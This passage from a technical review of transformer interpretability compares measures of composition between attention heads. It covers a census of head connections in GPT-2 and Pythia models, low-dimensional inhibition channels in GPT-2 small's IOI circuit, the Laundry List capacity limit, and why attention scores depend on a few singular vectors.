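| Same, with Turner and Strand's denominator | 0.096 | 0.083 | 1.16 |
| Projection Kernel | 6.17 | 5.33 | 1.16 |
| Shared component alone, squared score | 0.0156 | 0.0013 | 12 |

The individual principal angles would reveal the channel. The largest squared cosine in the example is 1, compared with about 0.31 for two random subspaces of this size. Summing all 64 values hides this difference.

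The kernel does have an advantage on real heads. In a two-layer model without MLPs, it was high only for the pairs linking the two strongest previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for just one of those pairs, and relatively high for many other pairs. In GPT-2 small, the two measures broadly agree across all pairs, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Restricting the comparison to top pairs automatically lowers the correlations, but the two measures' lists of strongest pairs do differ substantially.

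Yamagiwa and colleagues tested both measures against known circuits. They labelled 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads as having roles relevant to IOI, ranked all pairs of heads by each measure, and checked how well the top of each ranking picked out the labelled heads. They scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be roughly 0.25 for a random one. Averaged over the three types of composition, the kernel scored 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The kernel also did better in BLOOM-560M (0.268 to 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 to 0.190).

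A measure can score well on this test by finding heads that belong to the circuit, even if it pairs them wrongly. The kernel's 20 strongest query connections in GPT-2 small include a correct one, from inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6, and its strongest key connections include several from previous-token heads to induction heads. For values, only one of the top 20 connects two labelled heads (10.0 to 11.3). The known link from duplicate-token head 3.0 to inhibition head 7.9 is not on the list. Merullo and colleagues could see this link after splitting the matrices, and they traced the signal from 3.0 to two components. A two-dimensional channel can add at most about two to the kernel, and a difference that small is easy to miss when the random level is already above five.

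The kernel also leaves out the gains, so a direction that a head amplifies fifty times counts as much as one it scales to nearly zero. Because it compares the writer's output with only the reader's query weights, it also counts query directions that no key matches. The composition score avoids this by using the full QK matrix, in which such directions have a gain near zero. It isn't clear which treatment of gains is better, since attention scores in Pythia-160M often depended on some of the smallest singular values.

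The composition score also has a practical weakness. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that it changes substantially when researchers fold layer normalisation into the weights, even though folding doesn't change the model's output. Their main comparison used the weights before folding, so it doesn't show how well the score would perform after folding.

### A census of seven models

Wang folded the weights and then scored every possible connection between heads, neurons, the embeddings and the unembedding in seven models with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. There are about 630 million such connections in GPT-2 small and 134 billion in Pythia-6.9B. Multiplying full matrices for so many pairs would have been impractical, so Wang rearranged the formula to use mostly matrices as wide as a single head. With this change, Wang could map GPT-2 small in 15 seconds and Pythia-6.9B in 11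 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Averaged over the three types of composition, 70% to 89% of head pairs scored at least two standard deviations from chance, depending on the model. Many of these pairs scored below chance. Wang calls them avoidant, because the later head reads less of what the earlier head writes than it would if their directions were random. The table gives the percentage of pairs at least two standard deviations above chance, followed by the percentage at least two below.

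| Model | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160M | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
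| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

In every model, V-composition is more often avoidant than strongly coupled. This fits an observation by Elhage and colleagues that V-composition was rare in their small models without MLPs, but Wang does not settle why. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared heads within one layer of their four-layer model, they found similar effects, which they describe as very weak. The heads tended to read from distinct subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones.

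Wang's percentages measure how many pairs differ reliably from chance, not how many communicate. With 64 equal gains on both sides, a score only 4% above chance is already two standard deviations away. If most heads mainly use the same part of the residual stream, many pairs will score above chance without being specifically connected to each other. Training does organise the weights, since an untrained model shows almost none of this structure. The key and query results for the Pythia models need more caution because Wang's formula omits the rotary rotation, so it is exact only for a query and a key at the same position.

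The public training checkpoints of two Pythia models show that heads learned to read from one another before most of the avoidance developed. After 1,000 training steps, 61% of K-composition pairs and 73% of Q-composition pairs in Pythia-160M were already significantly above chance, and none were significantly below. The avoidant share of V-composition pairs in that model rose from 7% at step 1,000 to 45% at step 4,000 and 63% at the end of training. In Pythia-2.8B, it was zero at step 1,000, 9% at step 4,000 and 50% in the finished model.

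For two neurons, the score is the absolute cosine between the direction one writes to and the direction the other reads from, so any channel between them must be one-dimensional. Among the 623 million neuron pairs in GPT-2 small, chance alone would produce an expected 0.07 pairs with a cosine above 0.23. Wang counted 78,861 such pairs, including 2,066 above 0.5. On ordinary text, the activations of these 2,066 pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This suggests the model uses the connections, though two neurons can also be active together because they respond to the same input.

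### Communities of heads

Nearly half of the 28,512 possible head-to-head connections in GPT-2 small are significantly above chance, which is too many for a useful map. Wang therefore compared each connection with others of the same composition type that spanned the same number of layers, and kept the 1,051 that were exceptional even among trained heads.

Many of the connections link heads in distant layers. Wang found that 6.4% of head pairs in adjacent layers were linked, compared with 13.9% of pairs ten layers apart. Yamagiwa and colleagues also noticed that the composition score favours widely separated heads, but considered this a drawback because it obscured the flow of information from layer to layer. Neither Wang nor Yamagiwa and colleagues intervened on the long connections separately, so it is unclear whether these connections reflect long-range communication or a quirk of the measure.

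Wang then ran an algorithm that groups heads so that more links fall inside the groups than expected by chance. It found five communities in GPT-2 small, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five heads that Wang had identified as induction heads from their behaviour, along with name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Ten runs with different random seeds all placed these seven heads together. Previous-token head 4.11 had the highest K-composition score with every induction head, so here the plain score did reveal a known connection. This, together with the lack of an outlier among 4.11's components, would fit a wide channel.

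To test whether the community matters, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Random tokens are unpredictable the first time, but a model that can copy from context predicts them well the second time. The difference in average loss between the two halves, 12.40 nats in GPT-2 small, measures this ability. Wang then froze groups of heads at their average output, measured how much of the difference disappeared, and compared the results with those for random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

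| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Number of heads | Copying gain lost | Median loss for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other 24 in the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Freezing any set that includes the five induction heads should remove a large part of the gain, so the loss of 94.7% is not very surprising. The fairest test of the map is the set of 25 heads without them. Freezing that set removed 72.9% of the gain, while none of its five random control sets removed more than 3.5%. Freezing head 4.11 alone has little effect, and so does freezing the other 24, which removed 13.5%, less than the 36.1% removed by one of their own control sets. Only freezing all 25 together removes much of the gain, which suggests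 that some of the 24 can take over when 4.11 is frozen. Wang reports no control that adds 25 random heads to the five induction heads, so it's hard to tell how much the map's choice of the other heads contributed to the 94.7%.

GPT-2 medium gave an even clearer result. Freezing its five main induction heads removed only 4.7% of the gain, but freezing a community of 47 heads removed 93.4%, compared with 2.0% for random sets. The results for the other models are less convincing. In GPT-2 large, the community held 184 heads, and freezing random sets of that size removed more than 20%. In Pythia-2.8B, it held 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Freezing them removed 97.1%, while freezing the same number of heads from outside the community removed 2.9%, but these control heads were spread differently across the layers. Controls matched layer by layer had to include 222 of the community's own heads,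 and freezing them removed 90.5%. In GPT-Neo-125M, freezing even random sets drawn from outside the community removed 63.5%, so Wang doesn't count that model as evidence.

None of these ablations shows how many dimensions the heads use to communicate, because freezing a head blocks everything it sends. Wang's separate experiment, which deletes two dimensions of the residual stream, addresses this more directly.

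### Possible connections and actual traffic

All of these scores depend only on the weights, so a strong connection can still be idle on a given task.

Merullo and colleagues found an example while looking for new connections to name mover 9.9. Component 8.3.0 had a higher composition score with 9.9's QK matrix than any component of any other earlier head, and no previous study had linked the two. They measured 9.9's preference for the correct name on IOI prompts as its attention to that name minus its attention to the repeated one. Yet removing 8.3.0 lowered this difference, which is normally about 0.7, by less than 0.01.

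Head 8.3 seems instead to attend to earlier nouns that suit the current verb, as "pork" suits "eating". In 84 pairs of test sentences, its average attention to the noun was about 35% if the noun suited the verb and about 5% if it didn't. Merullo and colleagues suspected that 8.3 directs 9.9 towards words that could plausibly come next. When they added the component's output direction to the residual stream, 9.9's attention to the token that 8.3 had attended to rose from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect varied between examples.

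Wang states the same limitation for the whole map. The map shows which components the weights allow to communicate, but finding which ones do so on a particular input requires measuring the model's activations.

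## The inhibition channel in GPT-2 small

The best-studied narrow channel in a transformer runs from the inhibition heads of the IOI circuit (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) to name mover 9.9. The inhibition heads turn 9.9's attention away from the repeated name. Merullo and colleagues asked how many dimensions this channel uses. For simplicity, they studied only 9.9 as the reader, and found that the choice of name mover made little difference.

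*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) provides more recent evidence that the signal enters through the queries. It traced the name movers' inputs back to earlier heads on 100 IOI prompts and ranked those heads by contribution. The inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 among the inputs to the queries, but only 10 among the inputs to the keys.

### One component from each head

Component 8.6.2's composition score with head 9.9 is five standard deviations above the average for the 64 components of head 8.6. If those 64 scores followed a bell curve, the highest would typically be only about 2.3 standard deviations above average. Merullo and colleagues found that the other three inhibition heads also had one dominant component each. They found two in duplicate-token head 3.0, which feeds the inhibition heads.

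| Head | Role | Dominant components | Place by singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 | 2nd and 3rd |
| 7.3 | Inhibition | 7.3.1 | 2nd |
| 7.9 | Inhibition | 7.9.6 | 7th |
| 8.6 | Inhibition | 8.6.2 | 3rd |
| 8.10 | Inhibition | 8.10.1 | 2nd |

The numbering follows the size of the singular values, and none of the five heads uses its strongest component for these channels.

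To test whether the dominant components affect the model's behaviour, Merullo and colleagues zeroed one singular value at a time, rebuilt the head's weights from the rest, and ran the edited model on IOI prompts. Their inhibition score is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated name. The unedited model scores about 0.7.

Removing the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, or roughly 0.05 to 0.10. The effect is modest for a component that supposedly carries all the information a head sends, but each edit left the other three inhibition heads intact.

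Head 7.3 was an exception, since removing 7.3.1 had little effect even though its composition score stands out like the others. Head 7.3 may write very little along this direction on IOI prompts, or the other three heads may make up for the loss.

### A switch between two names

A rank-one component can only write multiples of a single vector, *v*, so head 8.6 sends a single number, the multiple of *v*, through component 8.6.2. On IOI prompts, the sign of this number depended on whether the model had to avoid the first or the second name.

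Merullo and colleagues then set the number themselves, either replacing a head's output with $\alpha v$ or adding $\alpha v$ to the residual stream, for values of $\alpha$ between −200 and 200. Replacing the output removed the effect of where the head was attending. Moving $\alpha$ across the range switched head 9.9's attention between the first and second names in the sentence, whatever the names were. The same value of $\alpha$ could therefore improve or worsen the model's prediction, depending on whether the correct name came first.

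The formula for attention scores shows what is surprising about this result. Let $x_d$ be the stream vector at the last position before the addition, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the normalised vectors at the first and second names. After the addition, the difference between 9.9's attention scores for the two names is proportional to

$$x_d^T W_{QK}\,(x_1 - x_2) + \alpha\, v^T W_{QK}\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

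Layer normalisation at the last position scales both scores by the same positive factor, so it doesn't affect which one is higher. The expression is a straight line in $\alpha$, so on any single prompt almost any direction *v* would reverse the preference if $\alpha$ were large enough and had the right sign. But for one sign of $\alpha$ to favour the same position on prompts with different names, $v^T W_{QK}(x_1 - x_2)$ must keep the same sign across those prompts. The stream at each name must therefore hold some information about the order of the names that doesn't depend on the names themselves, and head 9.9 must read it in its keys.

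The controls fit this account. Scaling random directions or 8.6.10, another component of head 8.6, did not control which position head 9.9 attended to. Scaling component 8.3.0, which has an even higher composition score with 9.9, changed the inhibition score but did not switch 9.9's attention between positions. These comparisons matter because an intervention can change a model's behaviour through directions that the model doesn't normally use.

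Merullo and colleagues also applied the top components of the inhibition heads together and chose which token those components attended to. They could make head 9.9 avoid either name by changing that token, so the token the components attend to determines the signal they send.

This switch corresponds to the position signal, the stronger of the two signals that Wang and colleagues had found in the inhibition heads' output. They suspected that it encodes the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name, because lengthening the start of the sentence barely changed the logit difference (from 3.56 to 3.57). On a prompt with two names, either a distance or an order is enough to identify the name to avoid.

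One number can distinguish two positions, but it can't easily also encode which of a hundred first names to avoid. Other dimensions probably carry the weaker signal about the name's identity.

*Beyond Components* (2025) examined head 9.9, which is at the receiving end of the channel. The head's raw attention score for a repeated mention of an entity was on average 2.31 points lower than for the first mention, and the paper links this pattern to inhibition. This is weak evidence for the channel that Merullo and colleagues describe, because it compares two mentions of the same name, while the switch chooses between two different names.

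### The channel from head 3.0

The inhibition heads get their information from earlier heads, and one of these links also looks narrow. Components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 of the duplicate-token head have far higher composition scores with component 7.9.6 than the head's other 62 components. Merullo and colleagues fed the model long sequences of random tokens with some duplicates inserted, and found that these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well. They concluded that head 3.0 sends the inhibition heads a signal that a token is a repeat through a two-dimensional channel.

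To signal which name to avoid, an inhibition head needs the position of the repeated name's earlier mention as well as a signal that the name is repeated. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so the repeat signal alone would be the same whether the first or the second name had to be avoided.

Wang and colleagues found evidence that this information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads together. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as the same replacement in the inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that reduction.

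The second dimension of 3.0's channel might hold the position, or the induction heads might supply it. The test on random tokens doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because it only measured whether a token was a repeat. So the channel is narrow in the weights, but its label may not describe everything it carries.

### What the top components leave out

Removing one component shows that the model uses it to some extent. Merullo and colleagues also did the opposite, keeping only one component in each of the four inhibition heads and removing the other 63.

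| What remains of the four inhibition heads | Inhibition score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.7 |
| Only the dominant component of each | 0.3 |
| Only the component with the largest singular value of each | 0.04 |

The last row shows that approximating each of these heads by its strongest direction, a common shortcut, would lose nearly all of the inhibition, even though that direction accounts for more of the head's squared gain than any other.

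In the middle row, four of the 256 components keep a little over 40% of the score, far more than four arbitrary components would be likely to keep. But one dimension per head still falls well short of reproducing 90% of the effect.

Some of the missing part may be the signal about the name's identity, and some may come from the method, since deleting 63 components has the same drawback as zero ablation. The softmax also makes the shares harder to interpret, because halving a difference in raw attention scores doesn't halve the difference in attention. Results for two, five or ten components per head would show whether the remainder lies in a few more directions or in dozens.

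The evidence so far suggests that each inhibition head sends a position signal that one direction can control, along with other information that also affects head 9.9. The finding of a one-dimensional channel applies only to the position signal, not to everything that passes between the heads.

### Three dimensions for a longer list

A switch with two settings is enough to choose between two names, so Merullo and colleagues designed the Laundry List task to test what happens with more candidates. A prompt might list a cup, a steak and a leash to buy, and then continue with "First, I will get the leash, the cup, and then the". The right answer is "steak", the only listed item that the second sentence hasn't mentioned. The second sentence shuffles the items and uses a different format, so induction heads can't solve the task by continuing a repeated sequence. Merullo and colleagues made 250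 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20, drawing the items from a set of 22.

GPT-2 small does poorly on this task, and its accuracy falls as the list grows. It tends to choose the last item on the first list, whether or not it is correct. The inhibition heads are highly active on these prompts, where they attend to the objects that have already appeared twice and inhibit them.

With more than two items, scaling a single component was no longer enough. It moved 9.9's attention to the first item or the last, but couldn't pick out each of the items between them. The attention formula explains why this is likely. When $\alpha v$ enters the stream, item *i* gets a score of the form

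$$s_i = a_i + \alpha\, b_i,$$

where $a_i$ comes from the rest of the query and $b_i$ measures how well the item's key matches *v*. For large positive $\alpha$, the item with the largest $b_i$ wins. For large negative $\alpha$, the item with the smallest $b_i$ wins. An item with an intermediate $b_i$ can win only over a limited range of $\alpha$, and only if its $a_i$ is high enough.

In two or more dimensions, each $b_i$ becomes a point, and $\alpha$ becomes a vector of scales. An item can win under a strong signal if its point is a corner of the shape that encloses all the points. A line segment has only two corners, but a polygon or a solid can have any number, so a few dimensions can in principle index a long list.

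Merullo and colleagues therefore varied three components at once. They ran all 250 prompts at each of the 9,261 combinations of scales from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, and recorded which item head 9.9 attended to most. The first and last items each had a region of the three-dimensional space of scales, and each item added to the list took up a new wedge between them.

The paper is inconsistent about which three components these were. It describes them as the top inhibition components and lists 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.6.10, but 8.6.10 was the control in the experiment with two names, where it failed to act as a switch. The third component was probably 8.10.1, the dominant component of the only effective inhibition head missing from the list, and "8.6.10" is probably an error in the text. This is worth checking before repeating the experiment.

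Each inhibition head has one dominant direction, but these directions differ enough to span a space that the name mover head 9.9 can use. Each inhibition head's channel may therefore be one-dimensional for this signal, while 9.9 receives the signal in three dimensions.

### The capacity limit

At around 9 or 10 items, the wedges became small and began to break up. Merullo and colleagues saw this as a capacity limit, where longer lists crowd the space and the model can't place its signal precisely enough to select one item.

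A simple calculation shows how crowding could have this effect. Suppose that the points for *N* items are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one, in two dimensions. When a signal of strength $\alpha$ points straight at one item, that item's score exceeds those of its nearest neighbours by

$$\alpha\left(1 - \cos\frac{360^\circ}{N}\right).$$

The advantage is $1.5\alpha$ for three items, $\alpha$ for four, $0.29\alpha$ for eight and $0.19\alpha$ for ten. The signal would need to be about eight times as strong with ten items as with three to make the same distinction. The real points aren't evenly spaced, and a third dimension lets them sit farther apart, but the separation still shrinks as the list grows.

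Merullo and colleagues then used the map to correct the model. For each prompt, they set the three components to a point in the region belonging to the correct item. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on three-item lists. On eight-item lists it rose to about 51%, roughly the original model's accuracy on four-item lists. In general, the corrected model did about as well on a list of a given length as the original did on a list half as long.

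This intervention shows that the final prediction depends on this small subspace, because supplying the right position there would not have helped if the mover heads did not use it. It is not a practical way to improve the model, since the experimenters had to know the position of the right answer to choose the setting.

The two accuracy figures suggest different problems on short and long lists. With three items, the space isn't crowded, yet the unmodified model fails on 36% of prompts. Setting the signal by hand removes more than half of those failures, so the main problem on short lists seems to be that the earlier heads compute the wrong setting. With eight items, the model still gets about half the answers wrong when the signal is set by hand. Crowding could explain that, but so could competing signals from other heads, or a coarse grid that missed the best settings. Merullo and colleagues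 acknowledge that the range they searched may not have been optimal.

The break-up also isn't perfectly gradual, since the maps for eight and ten items have irregular patches that don't fit the wedge pattern. The paper gives no sharp threshold, so a limit of "9 or 10 items" is a judgement from looking at the maps.

Larger models also get worse as the list grows, though more slowly. Merullo and colleagues tested OPT and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest Pythia model performed well up to about ten items. They did not rule out that scale could solve the problem, and they left open whether larger models use a higher-capacity version of the same mechanism or a different one.

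Work on a related kind of recall suggests that different mechanisms may be involved. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied how language models retrieve an entity that the context has paired with another. The usual explanation is that the model keeps an index of each pair's position and uses it to find the answer. This explains the behaviour with two or three groups of entities but doesn't generalise to more. The paper proposes two additional mechanisms, one that looks for the group containing the entity in the question and one that uses a direct pointer to the answer. A model with these alternatives wouldn't depend entirely on a small positional space, so its accuracy on long lists would be a poor measure of that space's capacity.

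### Beyond the original task

The Laundry List results support the idea that the model reuses the channel, since the same components matter for names and for household objects. However, both tasks use artificial prompts built around repetition. On ordinary web text, Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads are consistently active where a sequence is about to continue, as after "serotonin, dopamine, and", and that they attend to the earlier items. They argued that the heads do the same job there, but many of the examples they print for heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10 aren't lists. Attention patterns also don't show what a head writes, so these examples can't establish that the same one-dimensional signals are present.

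*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes a task on which the inhibition heads in GPT-2 medium were active but not useful. The task requires the model to name the colour of an object in a list. The heads spread their signal across all the candidate colours instead of singling out the wrong ones. Replacing their activations with activations from another input improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%, although such a replacement would normally do harm. The researchers suspected that the heads could help if they received the right signal.

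Merullo and colleagues also looked for the channel in Pythia-160M. Using path patching on IOI prompts, they found one inhibition head, 6.6, which affects mover head 9.5. Here too, removing a single component, 6.6.2, reduced inhibition far more than removing any other. An induction head in layer 4 had a high V-composition score with 6.6.2, which suggests a chain like the one in GPT-2 small, but they did not test that link further.

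They used Pythia's saved training checkpoints to follow the component as it formed. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the position of the name to avoid, and checked whether the activations along the final 6.6.2 direction fell into separate clusters. Adding the finished component to head 6.6 at earlier checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition. These effects suggest that the mover head could already read the direction before head 6.6 had fully learned to write to it.

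The replication makes it less likely that the channel is an accident of one training run, but it covers only one head, on the same task, in a model of similar size.

The larger limitation is that the method began with a known circuit. Earlier work had already described the relevant heads in GPT-2 small, but most heads in most models have no comparable description. Merullo and colleagues see their reliance on that work as a reason to keep building detailed knowledge of particular models. Franco and Crovella add that Merullo and colleagues picked the one or two relevant singular vectors by hand in each case, whereas Franco and Crovella's method selects vectors automatically for each input.

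## Why attention often depends on a few singular vectors

Merullo and colleagues found their channels by taking apart what a head writes. The same decomposition, applied to a head's QK matrix, takes apart what the head responds to. Each singular pair of that matrix has a direction $u_k$ on the query side, a direction $v_k$ on the key side and a gain $\sigma_k$. Substituting them into the formula for an attention score gives

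$$x_d^T W_{QK}\,x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_s).$$

In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the sum has 64 terms and reproduces the score exactly. A term can be large even when its gain is small, if the destination has a large component along $u_k$ and the source has a large component along $v_k$. On most inputs, a few terms account for nearly all of the score. Whether this is evidence about communication depends on how we count the terms and why training would concentrate a score in so few of them.

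### One term among four

Take a head of width 4 with singular values 8, 4, 2 and 1. The destination's dot products with the four query directions are 1, 0.5, 3 and −1. Three source tokens are available, and their dot products with the key directions are (1, 0.5, 4, 1) for "Mary", (1, −0.5, 0.5, 1) for "John" and (1, 1, −0.5, 0) for "store". Multiplying out gives these terms:

| Source token | Gain 8 | Gain 4 | Gain 2 | Gain 1 | Score |
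|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 8 | 1 | 24 | −1 | 32 |
| John | 8 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 9 |
| store | 8 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 7 |
| Mary minus the average of the other two | 0 | 0.5 | 24 | −0.5 | 24 |

After the softmax, nearly all of the attention goes to "Mary" because both "Mary" and the destination have large components along the directions of the singular pair with gain 2. The strongest pair adds 8 to every score, which the softmax cancels, so a rank-one approximation keeping only that pair would spread the attention evenly over the three tokens.

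### Counting the terms

The bottom row of the table is what Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, call relative attention. If $A'_{ds}$ is the score before the softmax and *m* source tokens are available, it is

$$c_{ds} = A'_{ds} - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq s} A'_{dj}.$$

Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it splits into the same 64 terms, with $x_s$ replaced by $x_s$ minus the average of the other source vectors. It is positive whenever a token gets more than an even share, 1/*m*, of the attention.

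High relative attention does not guarantee a large attention weight. With scores of 10, 50 and −100, the first token has a relative attention of 35, but in a head of width 64 the second token gets over 99% of the weight. This happens because the average score of the other tokens can be low even when one of them scores high. The same averaging affects the name movers. On a 16-token IOI prompt, relative attention compares "Mary" with 15 other tokens, only two of which are "John". Terms that separate names from ordinary words can therefore make up most of the total, even though the model's answer depends on the terms that separate one name from the other. There is some evidence of this in GPT-2 small. Franco and Crovella had earlier collected the 12 singular pairs that name mover 9.9 used most often, and the size of a token's component in the 12 key directions cleanly separated names from other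 words.

Franco and colleagues find the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the relative attention. In the example, one term is enough for "Mary", whereas rebuilding the raw score of 32 takes two.

A low count is weaker evidence than it looks, because positive and negative terms cancel. Suppose the 64 terms were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Their sum would usually be about eight times the size of a typical term, and the four or five largest terms would be enough to reach it. If the sum happened to be twice as large, it would take about nine. So a count of three is good evidence only if the total is large compared with a typical term.

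Franco and colleagues also used a measure of sparsity that doesn't depend on the total. For *n* terms $c_k$,

$$S = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k |c_k|\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k c_k^2}.$$

*S* is 1 if all the terms have the same size and 1/*n* if only one is nonzero. For the bottom row of the table, *S* is 0.27, close to the minimum of 0.25 for four terms. For a large set of draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, *S* would be about 0.64.

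Like any dimension count for a single prompt, both measures are informative only if the basis is chosen without looking at that prompt. Otherwise, one could align an axis with the key, and a single term would account for the whole attention score. The singular vectors meet this condition because they are computed from the weights alone.

### What the heads of two small models use

In GPT-2 small, the number of terms varies with the head's function. Franco and Crovella ran 256 IOI prompts and examined cases where a head put more than half its attention on one token. Inhibition head 8.6 repeatedly used about six of its 64 pairs. In one case, its score for a token was 28.1, enough to give that token 83% of the attention. Name mover 9.9 used a larger set, though some pairs recurred often. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad range of pairs, which makes sense for a head that must check whether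 two tokens are identical in every respect. When a head was not attending to a token, a few terms also dominated its score, but they were entirely different ones.

The sparsity isn't specific to IOI prompts, since the counts were also small on the first 21 tokens of 256 texts from The Pile, a large collection of varied documents.

Previous-token head 4.11 used mainly one pair of singular vectors, and Franco and Crovella concluded that detecting an adjacent token needs only one dimension. But one term can't easily do that alone. For a given destination, a term ranks the source tokens by their dot product with $v_k$, and this ranking is the same for all destinations whose dot product with $u_k$ has the same sign. A head that always attends one token back must give the highest score to a different token at each destination. The large term probably raises the scores of many tokens at once, and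 smaller terms pick out the right one. These counts used raw scores, which include whatever the softmax cancels, and that is a good reason to prefer relative attention.

The later study, by Franco and colleagues, used relative attention and followed 12 heads of Pythia-160M's IOI circuit through 130 training checkpoints: one previous-token head, three induction heads, three inhibition heads, four name movers and one copy-suppression head. By the end of training, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to rebuild the relative attention. The number of vectors needed and *S* both fell during training, although some heads stayed much less sparse than others.

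In the control with randomly rotated singular vectors, *S* did not fall, so a few large singular values can't be the cause of the sparsity. It must come from a match between the head's directions and what the residual stream contains. The control doesn't show whether the singular vectors are the best basis for seeing the sparsity, because another fixed basis for the same head might give terms that are just as sparse.

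The Pythia figures rest on a single prompt. Earlier work had also picked out these heads for their recognisable roles, and a head with a simple role is likely to need few terms. For GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues averaged over 128 IOI prompts and again found that most of the heads they examined needed few terms.

### A head that learns one pair of features

Franco and colleagues conjecture that training aligns a head's singular vectors with the features the head uses. This would explain the sparsity, because a token that contains only one or two of those features would produce only one or two large terms. They first tested this in the artificial model that stores 20 features in 10 dimensions, where they could see both the features and the singular vectors.

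In the simplest case, a head should attend when feature $x_1$ is in the query token and feature $y_1$ is in the key token. The QK matrix must give this pair a large score and all other pairs small scores. This pushes $W_{QK}\,y_1$ towards $x_1$ and away from the other query features, and likewise pushes $W_{QK}^\top x_1$ towards $y_1$ and away from the other key features. If $W_{QK}$ maps $y_1$ to the direction of $x_1$, and its transpose maps $x_1$ back to the direction of $y_1$, then the two vectors are a singular pair of $W_{QK}$.

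A theorem makes the argument precise. Each query token is the sum of a random subset of the features $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and each key token is the sum of a random subset of $y_1,\dots,y_N$. Write $\Sigma_X = \sum_i x_i x_i^T$, and likewise $\Sigma_Y$. Then the QK matrix that minimises the training loss is

$$W_{QK}^\star = \alpha\,(\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1)(\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1)^T$$

for some positive number $\alpha$. This matrix has rank one. Its singular vectors point along $\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$ and $\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1$, which are called whitened features.

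Two dimensions are enough to see what whitening does. Let the query features be $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then

$$\Sigma_X = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_X^{-1}x_1 = (1, -0.75).$$

The dot product of this vector with $x_1$ is 1, and with $x_2$ it is 0, so the head responds to $x_1$ and not to $x_2$, although the two features overlap heavily. However, the singular vector is tilted away from the feature it detects. The cosine between them is only 0.8, so reading the feature's direction from the singular vector would give the wrong answer. Multiplying the singular vector by $\Sigma_X$ recovers the correct direction. If the features are spread evenly over all directions, $\Sigma_X$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the singular vector points exactly along the feature.

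### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof assumes much of its conclusion, because the head is trained to imitate a second matrix, the teacher, that has rank one by definition. In the informal version, the target score is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. With more features than dimensions, generally no matrix can meet that target, because no direction responds only to $x_1$. The proof therefore uses the least-squares approximation to the ideal detector as the teacher.

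The proof also shows that no other matrix fits equally well. The loss is lowest when the head's attention matches the teacher's on every input. Two softmax outputs can be equal only if their scores differ by a constant shared by all the keys, and subtracting one key's score from the others removes that constant. Since the queries and the differences between keys vary in every direction, the head's matrix must then equal the teacher's. So if the task requires only one detector, the head ends up with one and its other dimensions go unused.

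Heads in a language model learn from errors in predicting the next token, not from an attention target, and they train alongside many other heads while the features they read are changing. The theorem holds the features fixed, assumes they occur independently, and describes the best possible solution rather than the one a finite training run reaches. It also covers only a single pair of features, so it doesn't address how many pairs a real head needs, which is the central question for the low-rank hypothesis.

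Several pairs can line up with singular vectors only if the features are nearly perpendicular to one another, because singular vectors always are. A second theorem explains why the features became nearly perpendicular in the artificial model, using a small case with two features on each side. It assumes that the QK matrix is fixed, the first pair is already aligned, and the training loss penalises overlap between features. The second key feature then becomes perpendicular to the first, provided that some perpendicular arrangement works equally well for the head's attention.

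The experiments cover training in which the matrix and the features change together, which neither theorem does. In a run with four feature pairs, the first singular vector settled on its feature at around step 1,500. The second kept moving until about step 4,000, after which its feature abruptly shifted to a new position. The pairs aligned in order of target score, highest first. Alignment also persisted under large changes in the number of features, the width of the head and the weight of the attention loss. It failed only when features were so rare that the two in a pair almost never appeared together.

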